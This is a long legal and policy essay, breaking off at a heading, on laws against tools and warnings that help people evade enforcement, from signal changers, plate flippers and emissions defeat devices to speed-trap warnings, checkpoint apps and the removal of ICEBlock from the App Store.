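Some tools that would be dangerous in private hands are useful to public services, so the law distinguishes between users. A traffic-signal changer lets an ambulance crew turn a red light green as they approach, but an ordinary driver could use one to avoid stopping at red lights. Congress added section 39 to Title 18 of the U.S. Code in 2005. Under that section, a person who knowingly sells a signal changer to a "nonqualifying user" faces up to a year in prison, and a nonqualifying user who operates one without authorization faces up to six months. Qualifying users act for a public agency, or for a company that the law authorizes to provide services such as firefighting, policing, emergency medicine or transit. The law exempts classroom use.

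The definition of the device is very broad, covering any mechanism that can change a traffic signal's timing or sequence. It applies regardless of the maker's intent, since the maker's purpose is the same whether the buyer is a fire department or a commuter. The heavier penalty for sellers is reasonable because a seller can ask for proof that a buyer works for a fire department, while a police officer who sees a light turn green has no particular reason to suspect the driver.

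The rules on jamming now make a similar distinction. Police forces want to jam the radio links of drones that threaten crowds or prisons, but section 333 contains no express exception for them. The FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2026), issued on July 2, concluded that federal agencies can jam drones without violating section 333. The section applies to any "person", and courts presume that this word excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. State and local governments count as persons, so a sheriff who jams a drone without federal authority can break the same law as a driver who jams police radar.

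Local police are exempt if they act under the SAFER SKIES Act of 2025, which requires them to have federal training and certification, use equipment from an approved federal list, and report each use within 48 hours. Federal contractors are exempt while a federal agency controls the equipment and takes responsibility for it. The exemption depends on supervision as well as on who the user is, so even a trained officer can lose it by exceeding the authority granted.

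### Hidden license plates

Lawmakers had an easier case against plate flippers than against detectors or signal changers. All 50 states already require drivers to keep their plates visible and legible, according to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), a column by the lawyer Timothy Pastore. A driver who hides a plate breaks that rule immediately, even without speeding or skipping a toll, while a driver with a detector may do nothing wrong except own it. Most recent plate laws therefore raise the penalties for hiding a plate, which was already illegal, and extend them to people who make, sell or own the equipment.

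Florida's law, in force since October 2025, covers any spray, coating or other material that interferes with a license plate's legibility, its visibility from an angle or its "detectability". The word "detectability" helps the law reach coatings that look harmless to a person but make the plate unreadable under infrared light. It may also cover computer-generated patterns that cause only cameras to misread the plate. Such conduct used to be a non-criminal traffic infraction in Florida, but it now carries up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine. A person who uses a plate-hiding device while committing or fleeing a crime faces up to five years in prison.

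Since September 2024, New York State has banned the sale of products specifically designed to hide plates from cameras. The ban depends on a product's purpose, so it doesn't apply to a shop selling an ordinary plate frame that happens to cover a digit. New York City's rules of April 2025 apply regardless of purpose. They prohibit glass and plastic covers, and also dirt or rust that makes a plate hard to read. An unreadable plate prevents toll billing whether or not the driver intended it, and cleaning a plate is a small burden.

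California's higher fine took effect in January 2026 and applies to makers as well as sellers. Pennsylvania imposes a $2,000 penalty for using or selling a flipper, and Illinois has also banned plate-obscuring devices. An entrepreneur at the 2026 CES electronics show was still promoting a frame that hides the whole plate when the driver taps a phone app. Pastore warned that bringing it to California could itself be a crime.

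Some buyers say they are resisting surveillance. Pastore rejects this and argues that dodging tolls and traffic cameras is simply lawbreaking. The complaint has some merit, since cameras also record people who have done nothing wrong. But hiding a plate is a poor remedy, because it does nothing for the privacy of anyone who obeys the law and prevents witnesses from identifying the car after a hit-and-run.

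### Defeat devices and Volkswagen

The Clean Air Act's rule on defeat devices depends mainly on what a part does. The U.S. Code (2009) prohibits making, selling or installing a vehicle part if "a principal effect" is to bypass, defeat or disable a pollution control. The seller must also have known, or had reason to know, that people would use it this way. (Whether an online marketplace counts as a seller is a separate dispute.) Sellers can point to a real benefit, because removing pollution controls can increase horsepower and improve mileage, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. But the rule requires only "a" principal effect, so a part that defeats pollution controls can be illegal even if better mileage is another principal effect.

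The act has an exception for repairs, which lets a mechanic disable a control temporarily if it works properly again afterward. Some manufacturers had taken the law to mean that outside mechanics couldn't do this. After a letter from the tractor maker John Deere, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) corrected them in January 2026, saying that the exception protects anyone making a genuine repair. The National Agricultural Law Center's *DOJ, EPA Clarify Stance on Diesel Vehicles Under the CAA* describes the episode.

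A modern diesel truck has an on-board diagnostic system that checks whether its pollution controls are working. If they fail and the driver ignores the warning, the system can shut the truck down or limit it to as little as five miles an hour. Mechanics who remove the controls therefore also alter the software so that it doesn't register the missing parts. Tracy Coiteux and her husband routinely told employees of their company to do both, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington.

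Volkswagen built the deception into its cars at the factory. Regulators test emissions in a laboratory, with the car's wheels on rollers and a driver following a fixed schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing software that recognized this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the difference by measuring exhaust during normal driving.

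Like a radar detector, this software sensed an inspection, and the car complied until the inspection was over. The laboratory's reading was accurate for the car as it ran that day. But an officer's radar reading is evidence only of one car's speed at one moment, while regulators use a laboratory test to predict how a whole model will perform in everyday use. Volkswagen made the test worthless for that purpose and used the results to get its cars approved. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

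### The retreat from criminal prosecution

Federal prosecutors charged mechanics like Coiteux under a Clean Air Act provision that sets a prison term of up to two years for falsifying or tampering with a required "monitoring device or method." Removing a filter or selling a defeat device is, on its own, a civil violation. The criminal penalty therefore depended on tampering with the diagnostic system, even though the missing filter causes the pollution.

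Coiteux argued that a diagnostic system is not a monitoring device in this sense, because it checks the pollution controls and doesn't measure the emissions. She also argued that the act does not require anyone to maintain one. A jury convicted her in May 2024 of conspiracy and eleven other violations, and the court sentenced her to four years of probation and a $10,000 fine. She appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

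The Justice Department reversed its position before that court ruled. In January 2026 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered prosecutors to drop pending criminal cases over defeat devices and bring no more, on the theory that the violations were only civil. Career lawyers at the EPA disagreed, according to CBS News. They argued in a memo that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as when new, so owners had to keep the diagnostics working. By mid-February the department was dismissing more than a dozen prosecutions, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026).

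President Trump went further in July and pardoned nine people convicted in such cases. He described their offense as "fixing their car", and many of the people convicted say they were helping truck owners who couldn't afford repairs. According to Guillén (2026), in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*, one man's logistics company had tampered with at least 13 of its own trucks. Another man, Aaron Rudolf, was connected to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 defeat devices, which the EPA compared to putting 11 million more vehicles on the road. He and his company were penalized $10 million, or about $40 per device. Helping owners with costly repairs may explain some of the smaller cases, but it is a weak excuse for a business on Rudolf's scale, or for the one that charged up to $4,500 a truck to disable the software remotely (Reichley, 2026, *Enforcement rollback,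 Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*).

Defeat devices remain illegal, with civil penalties of up to $5,911 per vehicle or device, according to *Important Legal and Policy Developments Continue to Reshape Compliance* (2026), an alert from the law firm VNF. Even in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, when the EPA made defeat devices a priority, it concluded 172 civil cases and only 17 criminal ones. Many states have their own bans. A later administration could bring charges over current offenses, because the time limit is five years. VNF doubts that the new policy would protect a manufacturer in Volkswagen's position, since those prosecutions also relied on fraud and false statements.

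Still, some sellers may treat a civil penalty as a business expense. Matt Geouge of North Carolina, who was also pardoned, sold more than 14,000 devices. The EPA said it warned him in 2015 and he kept selling them. He received a one-year prison sentence in 2022.

### Tills that lose sales, and Uber's Greyball

Tax authorities face a similar problem with cash registers. A restaurant owner can hide income with a program that deletes some cash sales from the till's records and adjusts the rest so that the totals still agree. Officials call the program a "zapper" if it is separate from the till's own software and "phantom-ware" if it is hidden inside it. An auditor sees books that look complete and plausible but understate the restaurant's sales.

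Washington State makes it a felony to knowingly sell, buy, install, use or possess software that removes sales from a till's records and hides the removal. Britain's Finance Act 2022 introduced civil penalties of up to £50,000 for making, supplying or promoting such software, with smaller penalties for possession. These laws can penalize possession with little risk to honest businesses, because a restaurant can cancel mistaken orders with ordinary till software that keeps a record of the cancellation. Only someone preparing to deceive an auditor, or studying how others do it, needs a program that hides the change.

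Uber's Greyball software was harder to classify. In March 2017 *The New York Times* revealed that Uber had used it to avoid officials in cities where its service was restricted or not yet legal. Inspectors would pose as passengers, order a ride and penalize the driver who came. Uber tried to work out which customers were inspectors and showed them a false version of the app, with imaginary cars or none. Portland, Oregon, later found that Uber had used Greyball to refuse 29 ride requests from city enforcement officers in December 2014.

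None of the tool bans described here covered Greyball, because it did not jam a signal, hide a plate, disable a pollution control or alter a tax record. Uber's own employees built and ran it, so there was no seller or buyer to penalize. Showing some customers a different screen also had honest uses, and Uber said it had used Greyball against fraudsters and people who might attack its drivers. A ban on the software would have covered those uses too. After the report, Uber said it would stop using Greyball against officials, and federal prosecutors opened an investigation, but no charges over the program are publicly known.

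## Warning others about the police: obstruction or free speech

Drivers can warn oncoming traffic of a speed trap by flashing their headlights, without any special equipment. Like a radar detector, the warning lets speeders slow down before the police can measure their speed. But the person who ends up in court may have been driving legally and only told others where the police were. British courts have considered since 1907 whether such warnings obstruct the police, and American courts have also had to consider whether the Constitution protects them as speech.

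### Bastable and Betts

Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 set a speed limit of 20 mph. According to Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses*, a court could not convict a driver on one witness's opinion of the car's speed, so the police timed cars over a measured furlong, an eighth of a mile. A plainclothes officer stood at each end, one with a white handkerchief to signal that a car was coming and the other with a stopwatch, and a third officer in uniform stopped offenders. The AA, a motoring organization then called the Automobile Association, recalls that driving 2 mph over the limit was enough to be stopped. A car covers a furlong in 22.5 seconds at 20 mph and only about two seconds faster at 22 mph, so a driver who slowed down even briefly could spoil the evidence.

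On March 4, 1906, two constables were timing cars on London Road in Croydon. William Little, a bystander, spent about 40 minutes signaling to approaching drivers with a sheet of newspaper, and once shouted "police trap". The police arrested him for willfully obstructing them. Magistrates cleared him, and the High Court upheld their decision in *Bastable v. Little* (1907). All the drivers had slowed down, but nobody had shown that any of them was speeding when Little signaled, and he had no connection with them. Lord Alverstone, the Chief Justice, thought that a passerby who warned a party of night poachers that the police were coming would not be guilty of obstruction either.

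The AA was doing the same thing on a larger scale. Motorists had founded it in 1905 to resist what they saw as police persecution, and it paid cyclists to find speed traps and wave its members down. Surrey magistrates convicted one scout, Fred Betts, and fined him £5. The High Court upheld the conviction in *Betts v. Stevens* (1910) because this time the police had seen that the cars were apparently already speeding when Betts warned them. Alverstone said that a man who gets a speeding driver to slow down, and so deprives the police of the only evidence a court will trust, is obstructing them.

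Mr Justice Darling, who sat in both cases, drew the distinction that British lawyers still cite. A warning is lawful if its purpose is to prevent an offense or to make a driver obey the law, but it is obstruction if the driver is already breaking the law and the purpose is to have the offense suspended "while there is danger of detection". In *Bastable* he had added that the driver would resume the offense once the danger had passed. *Speed of Motor Cars* (1909), a newspaper report of the Betts appeal in Papers Past, reports Darling as saying that the magistrates would not have convicted Betts if he had simply told a driver to slow down because the speed was dangerous.

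The two judges reached the same result for different reasons. Alverstone looked at what happened to the evidence, and Darling looked at the scout's purpose. Darling's reason is better, since a villager who waves at a speeding car because children are crossing may also ruin a police speed measurement. But the two waves look alike, so a court has to infer the purpose from the circumstances. That was easy with Betts, because his employer sent him out to protect its members from speed traps. Alverstone's remark about the poachers is hard to reconcile with his later judgment, because they too were in the middle of an offense and a warning would have helped them avoid being caught.

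### The missing salute

The AA said it regretted the conviction but would not withdraw any scouts. Its secretary, Stenson Cooke, said it would probably spend more on them, and complained that local authorities were making hundreds of pounds a week from drivers who were slightly over the limit. Scouts had worn a reversible badge and showed its red side to ask drivers to take more care. The AA dropped the badge in 1911, and scouts then saluted every passing car that carried the AA's emblem unless there was a speed trap ahead. The AA told members to stop and ask why whenever a scout failed to salute, an instruction it said "cannot be too strongly emphasised" (quoted in Haynes Motor Museum's *Are We There Yet?*).

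This gave a prosecutor very little basis for a case. People in Britain have no general legal duty to help the police with their inquiries, and a scout had no legal duty to salute a motorist. A scout who didn't salute might have been busy, or might not have noticed the emblem. The AA gave the code to tens of thousands of members, but knowing the code would not prove why one scout kept his hand down on one afternoon. Parliament could not sensibly have made it a crime not to salute. Anyone who can agree on a code in advance can get around a rule against warnings in this way, although the AA's method required scouts to salute members on every other occasion. The practice continued for three decades after the 20 mph limit ended. The AA ended the duty to salute in 1962, after critics pointed out that a patrolman on a motorcycle had to take a hand off the controls.

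In the 1920s, the police unsuccessfully prosecuted an AA scout who had told motorists to drive carefully along a stretch of the Great West Road. The AA said he had acted against its instructions. When the case came up in Parliament in 1926, according to Hansard, Captain Brass asked whether the police wanted to prevent dangerous driving or to let it happen so that they could catch people. The home secretary replied that their duty was first to carry out the law, and then to do everything possible for public safety. Most disputes about warnings center on Brass's question, because a warning that slows traffic improves safety but also makes it harder for the police to catch offenders.

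### Proving that the warned drivers were speeding

Later British cases have depended on what the prosecution could prove about the other drivers. In 1953 a court in Bedford fined a motorist for telling an allegedly speeding lorry driver that a police car was following him. Commercial Motor's *Warned Speeding Lorry Driver* cited *Betts* to explain the fine. Because the motorist had warned only one driver, there was no doubt about whom the motorist had helped.

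Charles Glendinning waved at other drivers on the A303, a main road in southern England, to warn them of a speed trap, according to Honest John's *Is it illegal to flash your headlights at oncoming drivers*. The High Court ruled for him in *Director of Public Prosecutions v. Glendinning* (2005) because there was no evidence that any of those drivers was speeding or likely to speed. The words "or likely to" go slightly further than *Betts*, where the cars were already over the limit. They suggest that someone could be guilty of obstruction for warning drivers who have not yet broken the law, if the prosecution can show that those drivers were likely to speed.

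In July 2010 Michael Thompson saw a mobile speed camera in Grimsby and flashed his headlights at oncoming cars, many of which seemed to be speeding. He said he wanted to stop drivers from braking dangerously when they saw the camera. Magistrates convicted him, finding that he knew the flashing would make drivers slow down and avoid prosecution. They fined him £175 plus £250 in costs. Darling would have asked whether Thompson's explanation was true, since it describes a lawful purpose. The magistrates relied instead on what he knew would happen, which is closer to Alverstone's approach.

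In *The conviction of Michael Thompson*, Green (2011) objected that nothing had stopped the officers from measuring the speed of any car they pointed the camera at. He added that lawyers advise clients every day on how to avoid criminal liability. The first point has some merit, but it would apply equally to Betts. The second is weaker, because a lawyer normally tells a client to obey the law in general, not just where police are checking speeds.

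The police in Britain still treat such warnings as a possible crime. Dorset Police's *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request* (2025) gives the maximum penalty as a month in prison and a £1,000 fine. When asked why navigation apps aren't prosecuted, the force replied that it understood apps such as Google Maps to show only fixed cameras. That answer doesn't explain Waze, which also shows patrol cars.

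### Elli's headlights

In November 2012, a police officer in Ellisville, Missouri, pulled over Michael Elli for flashing his headlights to warn oncoming drivers of a speed trap. Elli did not suspect any of them of breaking the law. The officer cited him under an ordinance that restricts flashing lights to vehicles such as school buses and ambulances. In municipal court, the judge told Elli that the standard fine for warning of a speed trap was $1,000. When Elli said he wanted to plead not guilty, the judge became agitated and asked whether he had ever heard of obstruction of justice. The city later dropped the charge, and Elli sued over its practice of stopping and fining people for these warnings.

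In *Elli v. City of Ellisville* (2014), Judge Henry Autrey of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled for a driver who had flashed his headlights to warn others about police. Autrey applied the Supreme Court's test, under which the First Amendment can protect conduct if the person intends a particular message and those who see it are very likely to understand it. Drivers commonly read flashed headlights as advice to slow down and drive carefully, and Missouri's revenue department recommends flashing them to warn of emergencies.

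The city suggested that flashing might also interfere with a police investigation. Autrey answered that the message was to bring one's driving "in conformity with the law". He pointed to Missouri's statute on hindering prosecution, which makes it a crime to warn people that the police are about to discover or arrest them, but exempts a warning given as part of an effort to make someone comply with the law. Darling drew a similar distinction, but Autrey applied it more generously. He accepted that a driver may flash to warn of a speed trap, and he did not ask whether the other drivers would speed up again afterward.

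Autrey ordered the city to stop, even though it had already changed its policy, because officers could have used a nearly identical state law instead. The city then agreed to make the order permanent, according to Reason's *Flashing Headlights To Warn of Speed Traps Permanently Protected in Missouri Town*. The decision is a weaker precedent than the result suggests, because it came from a trial court and the city offered no substantial argument on free speech. It also rested on Elli's undisputed account that he suspected none of the drivers of speeding, so he would probably have won in Britain too.

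### Friend's sign

The leading appellate decision arose from a police operation against distracted driving in Stamford, Connecticut, in April 2018. Michael Friend saw Sergeant Richard Gasparino standing behind a utility pole and apparently radioing other officers when he spotted someone on a phone. Friend thought this was underhanded, so he walked down the street and held up a sign reading "Cops Ahead". Gasparino took the sign and told him not to come back with another. Friend moved farther away with a bigger sign, and Gasparino arrested him for interfering with an officer and set bail at $25,000. Friend spent much of the night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. Inside Investigator reports that they said Friend had helped the police, because drivers who saw his signs got off their phones.

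Friend sued and lost in the trial court, which held that the sign expressed no opinion of public significance and that Gasparino had good enough reason to remove it even if the First Amendment protected it. The Second Circuit federal appeals court reversed that ruling in February 2023. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Cops Ahead" Sign Protected by First Amendment* (2023) reproduces much of Judge Steven Menashi's opinion. Menashi accepted that the Constitution does not protect speech integral to a crime, such as a tip to a co-conspirator about a search warrant. But he found no such crime here, because Friend was not working with the drivers, Connecticut's courts had limited the interference statute to physical conduct and fighting words, and the state's motor vehicle code has no rule against helping someone else commit a violation.

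Because Gasparino had acted against the sign's content, the court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means readily available. The trial judge had described the interest as saving lives "by stopping distracted drivers and issuing citations". Menashi called this circular because it made the officers' chosen method part of the goal. Silencing Friend is necessary by definition if the goal is to issue citations, but a sign that gets people to put down their phones may serve the goal of saving lives.

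Gasparino's side can reply that a driver who sees the sign puts the phone away for a few minutes, while one who gets a ticket may stop using it for months, as may others who hear about the ticket. Menashi allowed that enforcing distracted-driving laws might itself be a compelling interest, but held that the restriction could not be necessary when Connecticut had never passed a law against such warnings. The court expressly left open whether a state could pass one and what it would have to prove. Back in the trial court, Friend won on two of his three remaining claims in July 2024, and the judge refused Gasparino immunity on all three.

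### The lookout objection

Few people would call it free speech when a burglar's lookout shouts that a patrol car is coming. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, argues that a driver who flashes their headlights to warn others about police is doing much the same thing. He defines crime-facilitating speech as any communication that, intentionally or not, conveys information that makes it easier or safer to commit a crime or get away with one. It differs from incitement because the speaker doesn't have to persuade anybody. Speeders already want to speed, and they learn from the warning where they can do it without getting caught.

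The usual answer, which Autrey adopted, is that the flash encourages people to obey the law. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Flashing Headlights to Warn Oncoming Drivers of a Speed Trap* (2012), Volokh replied that lookouts often do this too, as when one tells would-be robbers to give up because a police car is driving by. This is a good reply to the claim that such encouragement settles the matter, but it does not show that the two warnings are equally harmful. The flash normally goes to strangers, many of whom are doing nothing wrong, and speeding is a minor offense.

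Volokh himself would not ban most of this speech. Much of it has lawful uses as well as criminal ones, and a person who publishes it usually can't tell which readers will use it for which purpose. He would deny constitutional protection in only three situations:

- The speaker tells a few people, knowing that they are likely to use the information to commit a crime or escape punishment.
- The information has almost no lawful use, as with other people's computer passwords.
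- The information could help cause an extraordinary disaster, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

He doubts that courts should rely on the speaker's purpose, which Darling thought decisive, because juries would have to guess at it. His rule depends mainly on who is listening and what the speaker knows about them.

This changes the outcome in some hard cases. Suppose a driver phones a friend who always speeds on a certain road and tells him where the police are. Volokh considers this a lookout's warning, which the Constitution would not protect, although he thinks prosecutors and legislators may reasonably leave such minor help alone. A driver who sees three cars racing toward a speed trap and flashes his headlights at them is in nearly the same position. Friend's sign is different because everyone on the street could read it and he could not know which drivers were holding phones.

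A broadcast to thousands is a harder case still. Some of the audience will almost certainly be speeding, so Darling's test would again depend on the broadcaster's purpose, and a broadcaster can always claim to want everyone to slow down. Volokh's approach would normally protect the broadcast, even though it helps far more speeders than a flash at three cars. The justification is that a large audience also includes many people with lawful uses for the information, such as checking whether the police place speed traps where accidents happen or where fines are easiest to collect. Volokh suspected that a public announcement may differ from a private tip in this way. He raised the question over mass text messages about a sheriff's sweeps in Arizona, and the Supreme Court has never squarely decided it.

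### France's danger zones and blackouts

France regulates the services that relay warnings. Its navigation services show drivers "danger zones", stretches of road that may contain a speed camera, instead of the camera's exact location. This makes it harder to do what Darling objected to. A driver who knows exactly where the camera is can slow down for it and speed up immediately afterward, but one who knows only the zone has to keep to the limit throughout. All drivers still get the warning, and they drive more carefully, as defenders of warnings say they want.

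Some police checks work only if drivers don't know about them. A French law of December 24, 2019 therefore allowed the authorities to temporarily stop navigation services from relaying users' messages around certain roadside checks. The law restricts the company, so the police don't have to find the driver who posted a warning or prove the driver's intent. In April 2021, the government issued a decree to apply the law. Coyote System, which makes a driving-assistance device that relays such messages, asked the Conseil d'État (2021), France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree. The court referred the question of whether the law was constitutional to the Conseil constitutionnel.

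Coyote argued that the law violated freedom of expression. According to the drivers' lobby 40 millions d'automobilistes (2021), the ban covered every message from users in the affected area, including those unrelated to the check. If so, a blackout meant to hide a police roadblock could also have hidden a warning about a broken-down truck. The Conseil constitutionnel struck down part of the provisions in its *Décision n° 2021-948 QPC du 24 novembre 2021* (2021).

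A blackout of all messages can also reveal the police, as the AA's members would have recognized. If an app suddenly shows no accidents, roadworks or patrol cars on a busy road, a regular user may guess that the police are there. Hiding only the reports of police would probably reveal less, because drivers are used to seeing roads with no reported patrols.

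## Drunk-driving checkpoint apps, immigration-agent trackers and the app stores

France passed a law to make navigation services stop relaying warnings, but American officials have mostly tried to get rid of evasion apps by writing to the companies that distribute them. Apple can remove an app from the iPhone's App Store in a day, without a statute, a trial or proof that anyone misused it. This makes an app store an attractive place to stop a dangerous tool, but it also gives officials a way to suppress speech that they might not be able to ban by law.

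### The senators' letter of 2011

On March 22, 2011, four Democratic senators, Harry Reid, Charles Schumer, Frank Lautenberg and Tom Udall, wrote to Apple, Google and Research In Motion (RIM), the maker of the BlackBerry. They objected to apps that showed the locations of police drunk-driving checkpoints. One app had a database of checkpoints updated in real time, and another, with more than 10 million users, let drivers alert each other. The senators asked the companies to remove the apps unless the developers took out the checkpoint function, according to the Office of Senator Tom Udall's *Senators Call on Smartphone Makers to Remove Apps that Help Drunk Drivers* (2011). In the copy addressed to Apple alone, which appears in AppleInsider's *Senators call for takedown of iPhone apps that locate DUI checkpoints* (2011), they asked only for removal. Taking out just the checkpoint function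 would have let users keep the apps' information on speed traps and red-light cameras.

RIM agreed the next day, while Apple and Google at first refused. Schumer pressed both companies again at a Senate hearing in May, and in June Apple changed its rules for developers. The Office of Senator Tom Udall's *Senators Announce that Apple Inc, in Major Change in Policy, Will Ban* quotes the new section 22.8, which said Apple would reject apps that contained checkpoints "not published by law enforcement agencies" or that "encourage and enable drunk driving". The senators welcomed the change but complained that older apps were still in the store, though they said they understood that Apple was reviewing them. They announced no similar change at Google.

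The first half of Apple's rule depends on where the information came from, so even a developer with good intentions can't show a checkpoint that only users have reported. The second half is a purpose test like the ones in the license-plate laws. Neither half covers speed traps, although the same apps displayed them. Apple seems to have accepted the senators' argument about drunk driving without extending it to lesser offenses, and iPhone users can still get police alerts from Waze.

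### Checkpoints that the police announce

The senators quoted a police captain who asked what purpose people could have for these apps "except to drink and drive". A sober driver may want to avoid a line of stopped cars. More importantly, police departments often announce checkpoints themselves. A checkpoint can stop only a small share of the drivers on the road that night, so it has to work mainly by persuading people who hear about it not to drive drunk. In *Ingersoll v. Palmer* (1987), California's supreme court reasoned that advance publicity both increases this deterrent effect and makes the stops less intrusive. An app that passes on the announcement therefore helps the police deter drunk driving.

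But an announcement that police will be out on Friday night gives someone who plans to drink a reason to take a taxi, while a live report of which street the police are on lets that person drive home by another road. People can use a phone when they are well over the limit, contrary to the argument of some of AppleInsider's readers that anyone sober enough to use the app was sober enough to drive.

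Apple's rule lets the police decide how much a checkpoint app can show. They can publish the street, only the date, or nothing, and an app may repeat whatever they release. This is reasonable for drunk driving, because police want the publicity and the public loses little by not knowing the exact corner. It would work badly for an agency that people want to watch because they distrust it, since the agency would decide how closely they could watch it by choosing which operations to announce.

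### New York and Waze

In February 2019, the New York Police Department made a similar demand of Google, which had bought Waze in 2013, telling it to stop Waze users from posting the locations of drunk-driving checkpoints. The department warned that people who posted them might be committing a crime by deliberately interfering with the enforcement of drunk-driving laws, and said it would pursue all legal remedies. Waze had a general police icon and no separate one for checkpoints, but users could add comments. To comply, Google would have had to screen the comments or drop police alerts altogether.

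Google answered that telling drivers about speed traps makes them more careful, and it kept the alerts. The department is not publicly known to have sued Google.

Google's answer avoided the complaint. A speeding driver who gets a warning can slow down within seconds, but a drunk driver can't sober up that quickly and can only use the warning to take a detour. The department's safety argument was good, but its legal position was weaker. It cited no statute that specifically banned checkpoint warnings, and four years later the federal appeals court that covers New York protected Michael Friend's "Cops Ahead" sign.

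### How ICEBlock left the App Store

Joshua Aaron's iPhone app ICEBlock let people report sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Apple approved the app in April 2025, according to Novaknown's *Apple’s ICE App Sweep Also Removed a Video Archive* (2026). Gadget Hacks reports that it alerted users within five miles of a sighting and deleted each report after four hours.

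CNN profiled Aaron that June. Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, described the administration's response in a letter to Google's parent company. White House officials and the acting head of ICE accused CNN of promoting the app and inciting violence. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, called ICEBlock an "obstruction of justice" and said of anyone who obstructed or assaulted officers, "we will hunt you down".

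Apple kept the app for three more months. On September 24 a gunman attacked an ICE office in Dallas, and two detainees died. On October 2 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, and Apple complied the same day. In a statement quoted in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* (Tsai, 2025), Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about "the safety risks associated with ICEBlock".

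Tsai was surprised that ICEBlock had lasted so long, since Apple already refused apps with crowdsourced checkpoints and, as far as he knew, neither kind of app was illegal. He also compared it to HKmap Live, an app for tracking the police in Hong Kong that Apple had removed in 2019. HKmap Live was still available as a website, but ICEBlock had no website or Android version, so Apple's decision alone ended its growth. People who already had ICEBlock could keep using it but could not get updates or move it to a new phone.

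### Officer safety and the right to watch

The government's central argument is that an app that shows neighbors where agents are also shows anyone who wants to shoot them. Agents often make arrests on residential streets, away from guarded buildings, and a live map would help an attacker find them. The risk matters even if only one user in a million is violent, because neither Apple nor the developer can identify that user in advance. In December 2025, Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) told Apple that such apps endangered officers, their families and their operations.

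The apps may also help people avoid arrest, and on this point the government has a better argument than the police have against speed-trap warnings. A speeder who is warned slows down and so obeys the law, but a person who is in the country unlawfully and stays indoors until the agents leave is still there unlawfully. Fred Betts, the motoring scout, was convicted in Surrey because he helped people who were already breaking the law.

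The committee weakened its argument by writing that the Dallas gunman had used ICEBlock to track agents before the attack. Aaron disputed this, saying that a crowdsourced app with a five-mile radius was a poor way to target a particular building, and Raskin later said there was no evidence that the gunman had used such apps. An attacker would not need an app to find an ICE office, because its location is fixed. The risk to agents on the street is more plausible, but Waze also shows where officers are, and Apple still distributes it. Apple could reply that several recent attacks on immigration agents justified treating the two apps differently for a time.

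The committee also quoted *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to punish speech that is intended to incite imminent lawless action and likely to do so. That case fits poorly because a pin on a map isn't a call to action. The pin is closer to what Volokh calls crime-facilitating speech.

The developers argue that ICE agents are public officials working in public, so people may watch and record them and tell others what they see. The *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026), filed in Chicago by the makers of a Facebook group and another app, relies on a 2012 appeals court decision that protected recordings of the police. Recordings can show when an official account is wrong, and Raskin cited reporting that footage had contradicted the government's version of some immigration operations. People who can lawfully stay in the country may also want to know where agents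 are, because they fear being injured or arrested by mistake in a raid. A ban on sharing sightings would therefore silence many people who are not hiding from anyone.

This is a strong argument, and it doesn't require the apps to be harmless. Its weakest part is the claim that the law is already settled. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the free-speech group that represented the Chicago plaintiffs, says in *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al* that courts have consistently protected speech about officers' public activities, including warnings about speed traps. But the court that protected Friend's sign left open whether a state could pass a law against such warnings. The agents' safety also gives the government a stronger reason than it had in Friend's case.

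### Choices, requests and threats

The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so a developer has no constitutional claim against Apple if its managers remove an app because they dislike it. Officials may ask Apple to remove an app, or criticize it for keeping one, as long as Apple is free to refuse. They may not use threats to make a company suppress constitutionally protected speech. Lawyers call such coercion "jawboning", although some use the word for any informal pressure.

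The Supreme Court ruled on an early example in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterward to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The state argued that the commission had only given advice, but the Court considered how a distributor would understand the notices and held that the practice was unconstitutional censorship.

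In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court asked whether an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as threatening government action in order to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

The senators' 2011 letter was persuasion by this standard. They asked politely and mentioned no penalty, and no individual senator can prosecute a company. Google refused without any known consequence. The companies had reason to keep the senators happy, since Reid led the Senate majority and Schumer could question their executives at a hearing, but if that made a request coercive, members of Congress could hardly ask companies for anything.

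New York's police came closer to making a threat in 2019, though no court had to decide whether they had made one. They told Google that its users might be committing crimes, and they had the power to arrest those users. But their promise to pursue legal remedies may have been an ordinary warning that they would sue, and Google's refusal suggests that it did not feel compelled.

Bondi told Fox News that officials had contacted Apple "demanding they remove" ICEBlock, and that Apple had done so. A demand from an attorney general, who oversees federal prosecutions, is harder to refuse than a letter from four senators, even if the wording is no harsher. Apple had already reviewed the app and decided it could stay, but it reversed that decision within hours of the demand.

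### The Chicago lawsuit

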